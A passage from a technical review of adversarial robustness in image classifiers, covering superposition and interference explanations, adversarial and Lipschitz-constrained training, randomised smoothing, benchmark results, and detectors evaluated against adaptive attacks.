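Gorton and Lewis controlled superposition through the training data, since a network can represent more features when few are active together. They trained 30 networks, with the probability that a feature was present ranging from 1 down to 0.1. They measured superposition as features per dimension, which is the sum of the squared weights in W, divided by the number of hidden values. Their printed formula divides by n, the number of features (100), but the quantity they describe requires dividing by the number of hidden values (20). The attack added a little noise, then took one gradient step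 to increase the reconstruction error, with an L2 budget of 10% of the average input norm.

Vulnerability rose with superposition, except for a dip where features form pairs with opposite directions. ReLU can separate the two features in a pair because when one is active, the other's reading is negative and ReLU sets it to zero.

One weakness of this test is that changing the sparsity changes the inputs as well as the network. Gorton and Lewis argue that this should work against the trend they found, since inputs with fewer active features leave fewer ReLUs open to an attack. Their second experiment avoids this problem by keeping the sparsity fixed and adding adversarial examples to the training data. The resulting networks were more robust and had fewer features per dimension. In the example they examined closely, different features overlapped about twice as much on average in the normal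 network as in the robust one.

The two experiments support the idea that superposition and robustness affect each other, but the amount of superposition doesn't determine robustness on its own. The adversarially trained networks were often more robust than normal ones with the same number of features per dimension. Gorton and Lewis suspect that the pattern of overlaps between features matters too.

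### Indirect evidence from ResNet18

Nobody knows the complete list of features in a real image classifier, so Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders to look for signs of superposition in ResNet18. They compared a normal network with three adversarially trained at L2 budgets of 1, 3 and 5. When allowed the same number of active features, the autoencoders reconstructed the more robust networks' representations more accurately. Gorton and Lewis take this to mean that those networks have less superposition, and say they can think of no other explanation for the lower error.

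Autoencoders could have lower error on robust networks for a reason other than superposition. A robust network may discard fine detail and vary mainly along a few directions, which would make its representations easier to compress by any method. Comparing the autoencoders with principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variance and does not model overlapping features, would help to test this. If principal component analysis improved just as much on the robust networks, the autoencoders' lower error would be weak evidence about superposition.

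The layer widths that Gorton and Lewis report also don't match a standard ResNet-18. They give 256, 512, 1,024 and 2,048 channels for the four residual stages, which are the widths of a ResNet-50, while a standard ResNet-18 has 64, 128, 256 and 512. Either the description is wrong or the experiment used a different network. Anyone repeating the experiment would need to know which, because the width also sets the size of the autoencoder.

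Another prediction is that attacks activate many features at once. In the last stage, an average of 126 autoencoder features were active for unaltered images and 351 for images altered with PGD. In the first stage, the average rose from 33 to 42. But FGSM raised the last-stage average only to 128, so an attack doesn't have to activate many more features there. The comparison also doesn't include random noise of the same size. An autoencoder trained on ordinary photographs may activate more features for any unfamiliar representation, whether or not the features interfere.

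### Predicting an attack from the overlaps

Stevinson and colleagues made the prediction more precise by calculating which perturbation an attack should find. In their synthetic task, each input value (or group of values, in some versions) is evidence for one class, and the true class is the one with the most evidence. Because this rule is known, they can recalculate the true class after every perturbation, which no one can do for photographs. The network is linear, with h = Wₑx and logits z_c = w_c·h, and h has fewer dimensions than there are classes.

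A perturbation δ changes the gap between the logits of a rival class k and the correct class j by (w_k − w_j)·Wₑδ. For a fixed L2 norm, this is largest when

δ is proportional to Wₑᵀ(w_k − w_j).

Training tends to align the class directions w_c with the encoder's directions for the same classes. The best change to each input value is then proportional to v_c·(v_k − v_j), which is how much more that value's direction overlaps with the direction of class k than with that of class j.

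The five directions spaced 72° apart around a circle, used earlier to illustrate interference, also serve as a small network for this task. The best way to move an input from class 1 to class 2 changes the evidence for classes 3 and 5 more than the evidence for classes 1 and 2:

| Class | Evidence before | Change | Evidence after | Logit before | Logit after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | −0.05 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.57 |
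| 2 | 0.50 | +0.05 | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| 3 | 0.20 | +0.08 | 0.28 | −0.39 | −0.19 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 | −0.73 | −0.73 |
| 5 | 0.20 | −0.08 | 0.12 | −0.06 | −0.26 |

Class 1 still has by far the most evidence, but the network now predicts class 2. A network with five perpendicular directions would score each class by its own evidence alone and still predict class 1.

Stevinson and colleagues compared the formula with perturbations found by PGD. The cosine similarity was 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 for 30 classes in 10 dimensions, and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions. Random directions gave about 0. This agreement is weaker evidence for interference than it looks, because the formula is the gradient of the logit gap, and PGD should follow that gradient in any linear network, with or without superposition.

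The controls provide better evidence. When the hidden layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, the class directions became perpendicular, and 1,000 attempts at several budgets produced no adversarial examples. Any perturbation that changed the decision also changed the true class. With the hidden width held fixed, robust accuracy fell as the number of classes grew. When Stevinson and colleagues forced one class direction to stay perpendicular to the others, attacks between the other classes did not change that class's inputs.

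### Why the geometry affects transfer

If an attack depends on how features overlap, it should transfer to networks with the same overlaps. Suppose a second network rotates every direction of the first by the same matrix Q. Its best perturbation is

(QWₑ)ᵀQ(w_k − w_j) = Wₑᵀ(w_k − w_j),

the same as before, because QᵀQ is the identity.

The effects can cancel in a network that arranges the classes differently. If a second network places the five classes around the circle in the order 1, 4, 2, 5, 3, the perturbation in the table leaves the gap between classes 1 and 2 at 0.54, because the changes to classes 3 and 5 offset the changes to classes 1 and 2.

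Stevinson and colleagues varied the correlations between inputs to control how similarly networks with different random starting weights arranged their features. When the inputs were independent, the arrangements differed and only 5% of attacks transferred from one network to another. When inputs came in correlated pairs, 33% transferred. When correlations linked all the classes in a ring, the networks learned nearly the same arrangement and 98% transferred. This could explain why networks trained on different photographs of the same classes share weaknesses, since the photographs would have similar correlations.

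### Vision transformers with a narrow layer

For images, Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers with a narrow layer just before the output. For every successful attack, they used the gradient of each class's logit with respect to the pixels to calculate how strongly the perturbation pushed that logit. They compared this with the push predicted from the overlaps between the output layer's class directions. They left out the original and target classes, for which the two values would agree automatically.

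On CIFAR-10, the correlation between the two was 0.89 when the narrow layer had 2 dimensions and 0.16 when it had 10. On CIFAR-100, it was 0.61 with 20 dimensions and 0.34 with 100. Networks without a narrow layer showed a similar trend when Stevinson and colleagues increased weight decay, a penalty on large weights. As the number of dimensions needed to account for 95% of the variance fell from 29 to 6, the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

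Some of this agreement follows from the network's structure. Every logit depends on the narrow layer, so when that layer has only two dimensions, the pushes on all ten classes can vary in only two independent ways. The most compressed CIFAR-10 networks were also much less accurate (58.7%) than those with 10 dimensions (89.3%), although Stevinson and colleagues found the same trend in overlaps in ResNet-50s whose accuracy changed less. The correlations describe the shape of successful attacks and don't measure how much interference weakens a network.

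The value of 0.16 also means that overlaps between class directions explained little of the structure of attacks on the 10-dimensional networks, even though those attacks still succeeded. Interference in earlier layers may have contributed, but this experiment doesn't measure it. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability, not that it is necessary. The two-number example shows that it isn't necessary, because its classifier is vulnerable even though each number has its own dimension.

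### Errors close to almost every input

The remaining explanation does not depend on the kind of features a network learns. In *Adversarial Spheres*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) trained networks to tell apart points on two concentric spheres in a high-dimensional space. The networks became very accurate, yet most of the points they classified correctly were close to a misclassified point. Gilmer and colleagues propose that a small but non-zero error rate is enough to cause this when the data fill a high-dimensional surface.

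On a sphere in n dimensions, errors are furthest from the other points when they form a single cap. If the cap covers 5% of the surface, it begins about 1.64/√n of the radius from the equator, and half of all points lie within that distance of the cap. For a CIFAR image, which has 3,072 values, this is only 3% of the radius. Reducing the error rate helps very little, since the distance is still only 5.6% of the radius at one error in a thousand and 8.6% at one in a million.

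*Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018) proves a related result for classes on a sphere and extends the analysis to images with pixel values between 0 and 1. If a class takes up enough of the space, nearly all of its points are close to the boundary, whatever the boundary's shape.

These results depend on how the data are distributed. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that photographs are not spread evenly over a sphere and may lie near a much lower-dimensional surface. It concludes that geometry alone probably does not explain practical adversarial examples. Even if images did cover a sphere evenly, networks would not have to be as vulnerable as they are. If the values of a CIFAR image have a root-mean-square size of 0.5, its norm is about 28, and 3% of that is about 0.8. But in experiments by Ilyas and colleagues, a normally trained network with an error rate of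 about 5% misclassified more than 95% of images under adversarial perturbations with an L2 norm of at most 0.25.

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018) argue in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* that when data lie on a low-dimensional surface, a classifier can separate the classes well on the surface and still be wrong just beside it. A surface with fewer dimensions has more directions leading away from it. Such errors can arise in a fully connected first layer because the gradient for each unit's weights is a sum of multiples of training images. The part of the weights perpendicular to all of those images therefore keeps its random starting value unless a penalty such as weight decay shrinks it. An attacker can use that part even though it has no connection with the classes.

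### Which explanations can hold together

| Explanation | Source of the weakness | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Non-robust features | Predictive patterns in the data that small changes can reverse | A network can learn the classes from perturbations alone |
| Interference | Features with overlapping directions | Attacks change unrelated features and become harder as overlaps shrink |
| Errors on a high-dimensional surface | A small set of errors close to most inputs | No classifier with the same error rate can exceed a certain robustness |
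| Directions away from the data | Weights that the training images don't constrain | Perturbations in these directions contain nothing useful about the class |

Most of these explanations can be true of the same network. A large error region close to an image doesn't determine which direction reaches it first, but non-robust features and interference both could. A feature that is easy to change may also interfere with others. Stevinson and colleagues see their account as complementing the existing ones.

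The two feature-based explanations differ on whether predictive but fragile patterns in the data would still make a network vulnerable if it stopped overlapping its features. According to Ilyas and colleagues, they would, however the network encodes them. In Stevinson and colleagues' account, robustness depends on the encoding, so the same feature could be robust in one network and fragile in another.

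The wrong-label experiment doesn't decide between the two explanations as it stands. Gorton and Lewis argue that interference also predicts its outcome, because the perturbations would contain combinations of useful features that interfere with the target class. But in the five-class example, more evidence for class 3 pushes the network towards class 2 only because of how that network arranges its features. A second network with perpendicular feature directions might learn to treat evidence for class 3 as evidence for class 2, and would then do badly on ordinary inputs.

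A more decisive experiment would control both proposed causes. Researchers could create image datasets with and without a faint pattern that predicts the class, and train networks with and without overlapping features on each. They would then attack all four kinds of network and repeat the wrong-label test, each time training a second network without overlaps on the resulting adversarial examples. If non-robust features are a separate cause, networks trained on images with the pattern should be vulnerable even without overlaps, and the second network should learn to classify ordinary images from their adversarial examples. If interference is a separate cause, networks with overlaps should be vulnerable even without the pattern, but the second network should learn little from their adversarial examples. Any vulnerability in networks with neither the pattern nor overlaps would need another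 cause, such as directions that the training images leave unconstrained.

Small versions of some of these conditions already exist. The two-number example is vulnerable, and it has a fragile, predictive feature but no overlaps. Stevinson and colleagues' synthetic network with perpendicular directions has neither such features nor overlaps, and no attack on it succeeded. For real image classifiers, the main obstacle is the difficulty of controlling overlaps in the hidden layers. A narrow layer before the output creates overlaps in that layer, but Gorton and Lewis know of no way to set the amount of superposition throughout a trained network.

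## Training layers to resist small changes

Ordinary training rewards any feature that lowers the loss, even one that a tiny change to the pixels can reverse. Adversarial training removes this reward by calculating the loss on attacked images. Mądry and colleagues express the goal as a min-max problem:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(x + δ, y; θ) ],

where θ stands for all the network's weights and E for the average over the training data. The inner maximum is the attack, which looks for the worst perturbation of each image against the current weights. The outer minimum is the training, which looks for weights that keep the loss low even then.

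Each update has three steps:

1. Take a batch of training images and run PGD on each one against the current weights.
2. Calculate the loss on the altered images, using the original labels.
3. Backpropagate that loss to the weights, adjust them, and discard the altered images.

The third step treats each perturbation as fixed, although the worst perturbation depends on the weights. This is valid if PGD has found the worst perturbation, because the gradient of the loss there is also the gradient of the maximum loss. PGD usually finds only an approximate maximum, so a low training loss doesn't guarantee resistance to a stronger attack.

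In the worked example, ordinary training strengthens the network's reliance on the difference between its two inputs, while adversarial training weakens that reliance. Near (1.0, 0.9), the network's margin is k times this difference, with k = 9. The difference is 0.1, but an attacker with a budget of 0.06 can change it to −0.02. Doubling k to 18 would lower the ordinary loss from 0.34 to 0.15 but raise the loss under attack from 0.79 to 0.89.

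### The cost in time and accuracy

Training with seven-step PGD needs eight forward and backward passes for each weight update, seven for the attack and one for the update itself. Training with FGSM needs two. In *Reliably fast adversarial training via latent adversarial perturbation*, Park and Lee (2021) timed both on CIFAR-10 with WideResNet-28-10, a residual network with 28 layers and many channels. Training took 383 minutes with PGD and 101 with FGSM, close to the expected ratio of four.

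FGSM training, which takes less computation, failed to make the network robust. The network classified 87.4% of unaltered images correctly but only 0.01% of those attacked with 50 steps of PGD from ten starting points. Researchers call this sudden drop in robustness during training "catastrophic overfitting". The loss function becomes strongly curved around each image, so a single step along the gradient no longer finds the most damaging perturbations, and training on such steps stops being useful.

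Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on ordinary images. *Understanding Robust Learning through the Lens of Representation Similarities* (Cianfarani et al., 2022) compares two networks with the same architecture, one trained normally and one trained adversarially. The normal network was 94.9% accurate on unaltered CIFAR-10 test images and 0% accurate under PGD with a budget of 8/255. The adversarially trained network was 87.6% accurate on the unaltered images and 44.2% accurate under the same attack. It was 98.2% accurate on attacked training images, so it had enough capacity to resist attacks on images it had seen, but much of this resistance did not carry over to new ones.

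### Changes in the representations

To compare layers of different widths, Cianfarani and colleagues used centred kernel alignment (CKA). Let X and Y hold two layers' representations of the same images, one image per row, with the mean of each column subtracted. Then

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The result is 1 if the two layers arrange the images in the same way, apart from a rotation and a uniform change of scale, and close to 0 if the arrangements are unrelated.

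In normally trained networks, neighbouring layers formed blocks, and the layers within a block were similar to each other but different from the rest. Adversarial training weakened these blocks and made even distant layers similar, and training against larger perturbations strengthened the effect. Cianfarani and colleagues infer that the harder task uses more of the network's capacity and leaves its layers less specialised. But making the network about ten times wider changed the pattern little, so a shortage of capacity may be only part of the explanation.

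They also compared the representations of attacked images with those of the originals. In normal networks, these stayed similar through as much as the first third of the layers, then the similarity fell almost to zero by the output. In robust networks, the similarity stayed high until about the last ten layers. CKA depends mostly on the large differences between images, so an early layer can look almost unaffected even though it already carries the decisive change, as with the linear probes.

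Engstrom and colleagues found that robust networks are also easier to inspect. On a robust ResNet-50, maximising one activation in the last hidden layer produced recognisable features without the penalties or image generator that feature visualisation usually needs. Maximising the same activation from different starting images produced the same concept, which also appeared in the test photographs where that activation was highest.

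The searches for images with matching representations suggested that the last hidden representation also became easier to invert. Reconstructions from robust networks resembled their targets, even when the target was a structured random pattern or belonged to a class absent from training. Engstrom and colleagues also moved gradually from one image's representation to another's and recovered plausible images along the way. Their explanation is that people ignore small perturbations, so a network that must ignore them too is more likely to use features that people recognise. Gorton and Lewis found indirect evidence that robust networks have less superposition, which might also contribute.

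### Perturbing the hidden layers

Adversarial training normally perturbs only the pixels, but the first attempt, in 2013, also perturbed the hidden layers. Szegedy and colleagues trained a fully connected MNIST network with two hidden layers of 100 units. They kept a separate pool of adversarial examples for each layer's output, continually replaced some of the examples, and used each pool to train all the layers above. The test error fell below 1.2%, compared with 1.6% for weight decay alone and about 1.3% for dropout, which randomly switches off units during training.

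Szegedy and colleagues saw an improvement only when they generated adversarial examples for each layer's output. Examples for the higher layers seemed much more useful than those for the input or lower layers, but they call this an initial observation and give no figures for individual layers. On 10,000 test digits, the network made only about ten fewer errors than one trained with dropout, a difference that could be due to chance. They measured ordinary test error, so the result doesn't show that the network resisted attacks.

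Liu, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Training Robust Deep Neural Networks via Adversarial Noise Propagation*, came to the opposite conclusion about depth. Their method feeds the network unaltered images and adds a perturbation rₘ to each chosen hidden layer, just before ReLU. Backpropagation already calculates the gradient gₘ of the loss at every layer, so finding the perturbations needs no separate attack. Each batch goes through k rounds of

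rₘ ← (1 − η) rₘ + (ε/k) gₘ/‖gₘ‖,

and each round also updates the weights. Here η controls how quickly old perturbations fade, and ε sets the size of the new ones.

On a VGG-16 for CIFAR-10, perturbing the first four layers gave the best robustness, and perturbing deeper ones as well didn't help. When Liu and colleagues perturbed one layer at a time, deeper layers gave less robustness. They point out that a perturbation in an early layer passes through more weight matrices, so it can have a greater effect on the output.

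For these comparisons, they measured accuracy on images with common corruptions and under FGSM, a weak attack. Under PGD with a budget of 8/255, their method was only 28.9% accurate, compared with 41.4% for ordinary adversarial training. It was more accurate under Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack (48.1% versus 42.4%) and on unaltered images (91.7% versus 83.1%). The method therefore offers a different trade-off, but it doesn't replace training against PGD.

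Park and Lee used hidden perturbations to repair FGSM training. One backward pass gives the gradient at the input and at every hidden layer, and their method adds

δₖ = ηₖ sign(∇L at layer k)

to the input and two hidden layers at once. To a first approximation, each perturbation raises the loss by ηₖ times the sum of the absolute values of that layer's gradient. Training therefore penalises large gradients in the hidden layers, which also keeps the loss closer to linear and makes a single step a better guide to the worst perturbation.

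The results on CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255, were:

| Training | Unaltered images | PGD, 50 steps | AutoAttack | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 7 steps | 84.9% | 51.6% | 48.7% | 383 |
| FGSM | 87.4% | 0.01% | 0.0% | 101 |
| Input and hidden layers, one step | 85.9% | 47.1% | 44.6% | 105 |

Park and Lee's results depended heavily on which hidden layers they perturbed. They divided the network into four groups of layers and perturbed the last layer of the first two. When they perturbed the last two groups instead, accuracy under PGD and AutoAttack fell to zero, even though they still perturbed the input. Perturbing all four groups brought accuracy under AutoAttack back up to 43.6% but lowered accuracy on unaltered images to 81.4%.

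The experiments disagree about which layers matter, but they measured different things:

| | Szegedy and colleagues | Liu and colleagues | Park and Lee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | Two hidden layers, MNIST | VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-10 |
| Perturbations | A stored pool for each layer | New for each batch, over several rounds | One step at the input and hidden layers together |
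| Measure | Ordinary test error | FGSM and common corruptions | PGD and AutoAttack |
| Most useful hidden layers | Higher | First four | First two of four groups |

Perturbing a late layer trains the layers after it to tolerate changes. This may lower ordinary test error, but the earlier layers can still amplify a change in the pixels. A pixel attack must pass through those early layers, which may be why perturbing them helps more against such attacks. The evidence doesn't fully isolate the effect of depth, because Park and Lee used a step of 8/255 in every layer, and the same step can be large for one layer's activations and small for another's.

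### Layers with a fixed norm

Training a network on perturbed images does not prove that no attack can succeed. Another approach limits the operator norm of every layer. This keeps the product of the norms small, and that product bounds how much a perturbation can change the output. The margin between the top two class scores then certifies that perturbations below a certain size cannot change the classification. Szegedy and colleagues proposed penalising the layers' bounds, but many later designs build the limit into the layers themselves.

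The natural choice is an orthogonal matrix (WᵀW = I), which rotates or reflects vectors and preserves every distance. A chain of orthogonal matrices has an operator norm of exactly 1, so the linear layers don't have the misalignment that makes the product bound so loose for ordinary networks. Activation functions can still shorten vectors. ReLU turns (3, −4), which has length 5, into (3, 0), which has length 3, while taking absolute values gives (3, 4) and keeps the length at 5.

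The certified radius still depends on the margin, so training must also move the decision boundary away from the images. *LiST* (2026) adds that a rigid norm limit often prevents a network from learning the large margins that certification needs.

In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) tried to make such networks much larger. An ordinary gradient step would make the weight matrices no longer orthogonal, so their method multiplies each matrix by another orthogonal one, the exponential of a small skew-symmetric matrix (one whose transpose is its negative). Because the training steps are small, the first few terms of the exponential's series are accurate enough. Once per epoch, the method replaces each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one to remove the accumulated error.

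Hu and colleagues proved that a convolutional filter acting on one channel, with the image's edges wrapped around, preserves all distances only if it has a single non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a filter shifts the image and may reverse its sign, but cannot blur it or detect edges. LipNeXt therefore shifts a small share of its channels by one position in each direction and uses orthogonal matrices to mix the channels at each position. It also omits self-attention, whose Lipschitz constant is hard to control.

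The resulting certificate covers every L2 perturbation within a stated radius and can be calculated without a search. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and whose certificate covers the whole perturbation budget. Earlier networks of this kind usually had no more than 32 million weights and struggled to fit even CIFAR-100. LipNeXt has versions with one to two billion weights. Hu and colleagues report that its certified accuracy on ImageNet, at an L2 budget of 1, is up to eight percentage points higher than that of earlier Lipschitz networks.

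An L2 budget of 1 is small for a large photograph. On a 224×224 image, it allows a root-mean-square change of about two-thirds of one 8-bit step per colour value. An L-infinity budget of 4/255, a common choice for testing ImageNet networks, allows an L2 norm of up to 6.1, so a certificate at radius 1 leaves most of that region uncovered.

### Robust networks with large norms

In *Large Norms of CNN Layers Do Not Hurt Adversarial Robustness* (2021), Liang and Huang found that adversarially trained networks had layer norms comparable to or larger than those of normally trained networks. They trained four convolutional architectures on CIFAR-10, each normally and with three forms of adversarial training, and calculated the norm of every layer. The adversarially trained ResNet and SENet had especially large norms. If large layer norms caused adversarial vulnerability, adversarial training should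 reduce them.

Large layer norms can be harmless. Suppose the first layer multiplies an input by 1,000 and copies the result into two hidden units, and the second layer multiplies both units by 1,000 and subtracts one from the other. Both layers have large norms, but the output is always zero. Liang and Huang prove more generally that a network's layers can have arbitrarily large norms while its Lipschitz constant is 0. They also prove that if images of different classes are more than two budgets apart, a perfectly robust network can have an arbitrarily large global Lipschitz constant, because its output can change steeply in regions far from the data.

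They also tried reducing the norms directly. With budgets of 4/255 and 8/255, accuracy under AutoAttack was essentially zero for every penalty they tried, so they used only 1/255. At that budget, a ResNet-18 without a penalty had 37.0% accuracy. Strong weight decay lowered this to 28.2%, but limiting the layers' singular values to 1.5 raised it to 43.2%. The strongest penalties usually reduced robustness, while some milder ones improved it, so the experiments don't show that smaller norms always reduce robustness.

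Liang and Huang measured the largest sum of absolute weights in any row of a weight matrix, which bounds the growth of L-infinity changes. The L2 operator norm can behave differently, and for a matrix with 4,096 columns it can be as small as 1/64 of that sum. Normalisation layers, which rescale each channel, can also compensate for large weights in the convolution before them.

Norm limits are still useful despite these findings, because a proof based on layer bounds needs small norms even if robustness doesn't. But the limits can lower accuracy. Liang and Huang tested one network with orthogonal convolutions and found 72.2% accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images and 8.4% under AutoAttack at 8/255, when the best adversarially trained networks reached about 59.5%. This comparison puts the orthogonal network at a disadvantage, because its design limits the growth of L2 changes.

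### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing gives a certificate without any bound on the layers. It takes an existing classifier f, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the image many times, and returns the class that f chooses most often. Suppose f gives this class for a share p of all possible noise vectors, with p above one half. No perturbation δ can then change the smoothed classifier's answer as long as

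‖δ‖₂ < σ Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a normally distributed value falls with probability p.

The proof is based on the worst arrangement of f's errors. A perturbation δ moves the centre of the noise, and the class loses the most probability if all the errors lie beyond a flat boundary perpendicular to δ. Its probability then falls from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂/σ), which equals one half at the certified radius. The proof doesn't depend on the internal structure of f, so the method also works for vision transformers and other networks without a useful Lipschitz bound.

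With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, the radius is 0.58. Nobody can calculate p exactly for a deep network, so it has to be estimated from random samples. This makes the guarantee probabilistic, as Hu and colleagues point out, while a Lipschitz certificate is deterministic. If 1,000 noisy copies all receive the same class, we can be 99.9% confident that p is at least 0.993, which gives a radius of 0.62. If 100,000 copies all receive the same class, the radius rises to 0.95, but each copy needs its own forward pass.

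More noise allows a larger radius but also hides more of the image. Covering an L-infinity budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 requires a radius of 1.74. With σ = 1, a p of 0.96 would be enough, but the noise would be as large as the full range from black to white. The guarantee applies only to the smoothed classifier, so f may still be easy to attack on its own.

### Current accuracy

*LiST* describes how certificates and attacks bracket the true robust accuracy:

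certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack.

Certified accuracy can understate a network's robustness because a certificate can miss images that are actually safe, while accuracy under attack can overstate it because the attack can miss perturbations that would succeed. The two figures bound the true robust accuracy only if they refer to the same network, norm and perturbation budget.

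The public leaderboard RobustBench measures accuracy under AutoAttack. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared its 186 adversarially trained networks, published between 2018 and 2024, with normally trained ones. The last column uses only networks for which he found a normal result for exactly the same architecture:

| Dataset and budget | Networks | Mean accuracy, unaltered | Mean accuracy, AutoAttack | Mean loss of ordinary accuracy |
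|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.9 points |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | 4.0 points |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 14.0 points |
| ImageNet, L-infinity 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 points |

The loss may be larger than the last column shows. Some of the robust networks had extra training data, and Bunzel's normal ImageNet results come from an older training recipe, although better ones exist.

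The best CIFAR-10 network in his comparison, a WideResNet-94-16 with a modification called MeanSparse, is 93.6% accurate on unaltered images and 75.28% accurate under AutoAttack at 8/255. The attack changes the answer for about one in five of the images the network classifies correctly. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) ranks another WideResNet-94-16, by Bartoldson and colleagues, first on CIFAR-10, so the two papers may have used different versions of the leaderboard.

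The best results have improved gradually. *Initial Query*, a page on Nicholas Carlini's website, includes an older copy of the leaderboard on which the best result is 71.07%, from 2023. The best entry cited in August 2024 was 73.71%. The two leading networks of 2023 were each trained on 50 million additional synthetic images, a thousand times the size of CIFAR-10's training set, but still misclassified more than a quarter of the test images under attack.

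Robust networks have come closer to normal networks in ordinary accuracy. The ten most robust networks for each budget trailed the best normal classifier by an average of 5.9 percentage points on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, 13.1 on ImageNet and 21.2 on CIFAR-100. MixedNUTS, which combines a robust classifier with a normal one, had the smallest gap on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, at 4.3 points.

The evidence on scaling is more encouraging for certified networks. Earlier designs soon stopped improving as they grew, but Hu and colleagues found that LipNeXt kept improving up to billions of weights. This suggests that the older designs, and not only the certificates, had been limiting accuracy. It doesn't establish how far the improvement will continue, or whether larger networks can certify the much larger regions that L-infinity attacks use.

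## Testing defences that rely on hidden layers

Even the best adversarially trained networks fail on many attacked images, so researchers have also looked for defences in the hidden layers of ordinary networks. In Fort and Lakshminarayanan's probe experiments, an attack on the output left most earlier layers' predictions correct, which suggests two kinds of defence. A detector can flag an image when the layers predict different classes, or the layers can vote on the class so that a few wrong predictions don't decide it. Voting is harder because it has to recover the right class, while a detector only has to reject the image.

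### Flagging inputs whose layers disagree

Yun and colleagues based a detector on their hypothesis that attacks cause unusually large growth at a few layers. They had measured this growth by comparing each attacked image with its original, which a deployed detector doesn't have. Their detector therefore applies two tests to a single image, and they fitted both using only ordinary images.

The recovery test uses small networks, each trained to reconstruct one earlier layer from the last hidden layer. If an attack makes the last layer inconsistent with the earlier ones, the squared reconstruction errors eₖ should rise. For m reconstructed layers, the score is

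(ln m − H) × ln(average eₖ),

where H is the entropy of the errors after softmax, a measure of how evenly they are spread. Errors of 2 at each of four layers give a score of 0. Errors of 1, 1, 5 and 1 have the same average but give 0.78, because one layer dominates.

The recovery test depends mainly on its second factor, the size of the errors. The first factor, which expresses the idea of a few large shifts, contributes little. Yun and colleagues measured detection by the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen attacked image scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one. Removing the first factor lowered the average AUC from 96.4% to 95.4%, while removing the second lowered it to 86.4%.

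The logit test applies a few slight transformations to the image and calculates

ln(H(p) × change in prediction) − ln(change in hidden layers),

averaged over the transformations, where H(p) is the entropy of the predicted probabilities. Training on ordinary images selects transformations that change the hidden layers but leave the prediction stable. If the same transformations change an image's prediction, its score rises.

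To combine the tests, the detector measures how many standard deviations each score is from its typical value for ordinary images, then adds the squares. An unusually low score therefore raises the total as much as an unusually high one. A separate set of ordinary images determines the threshold for a chosen false-positive rate, the share of ordinary images flagged by mistake.

### Detection at low false-positive rates

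On a ResNet-110 for CIFAR-10, with an L-infinity budget of 8/255, the detector flagged these shares of attacked images:

| Attack | 5% false positives | 10% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 84.8% | 94.1% | 99.9% |
| PGD | 99.3% | 99.7% | 99.95% |
| Carlini and Wagner | 90.5% | 96.5% | 99.97% |
| AutoAttack | 88.9% | 89.9% | 93.9% |

At a false-positive rate of 1%, the detector flagged only 57.7% of FGSM images. A low false-positive rate matters because attacks may be rare. If one image in 1,000 is an attack and the detector flags 87% of attacks and 5% of ordinary images, fewer than 2% of the images it flags are attacks. At the 1% false-positive rate, still only about 5% are attacks.

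Yun and colleagues also report an AUC of 99.99% for AutoAttack, which is incompatible with the last row of the table. At the threshold that flags half of all ordinary images, the detector missed 6.1% of the AutoAttack images. Those images scored lower than at least half of the ordinary ones, so the AUC can't exceed about 97%. The two results must come from different sets of scores, and the table is a better guide to how the detector performs at a fixed threshold.

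### When the attack includes the detector

None of those attacks took the detector into account. In an adaptive evaluation, the attack has to change the class and also keep the detector's score below the threshold. Yun and colleagues tried two such attacks. One keeps the two objectives' gradients from interfering with each other, and the other adds the detector's score to the loss. The table gives the result for the weighting that did most damage at 5% false positives. An attacked image counts as a success for the defence if the network classifies it correctly or the detector flags it:

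| Test, L-infinity budget 8/255 | 5% false positives | 50% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Separate gradients | 33.7% | 80.8% |
| Combined loss | 20.7% | 68.5% |
| Combined loss, adversarially trained network | 93.3% | 96.3% |
| Random flagging, network always wrong | 5% | 50% |

The last row is a calculated baseline. A detector that flags half of all images at random would score 50% on this measure, so results at high false-positive rates look better than they are. At a 5% false-positive rate, the detector clearly beats random flagging, but about four out of five attacks in the strongest test succeeded. That test used the largest of the three weights given to the detector's score, so an untested weight might do more damage.

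The 93.3% result for the adversarially trained network is much better, but it depends on the classifier and the attack. In another adaptive test, a classifier with 55.9% robust accuracy on its own reached 83.1% with the detector. The detector flagged 73% of all attacked images, but only about 62% of those the classifier got wrong. Because the detector was more likely to miss the images the classifier got wrong, multiplying their separate failure rates would have overestimated the protection.

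Yun and colleagues offer one reason why the detector makes attacks harder. They compared the gradient for causing an error with the gradient for lowering the recovery score. On images altered by successful PGD attacks that were not designed to evade the detector, the two gradients had a median cosine of −0.76, so they pointed in largely opposite directions. On unaltered images the median was −0.03. The two goals therefore conflict strongly by the end of such an attack, but this doesn't show that they conflict for every way of altering an image to cause an error.

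An attack that queries the classifier without calculating gradients reduced the undefended network to 5.5% accuracy, but the defended system remained at 97.6%. The attack never queried the detector's score, so this result provides little evidence of how the defence would perform against an attacker who tries to avoid detection.

### Harmless changes that trigger alarms

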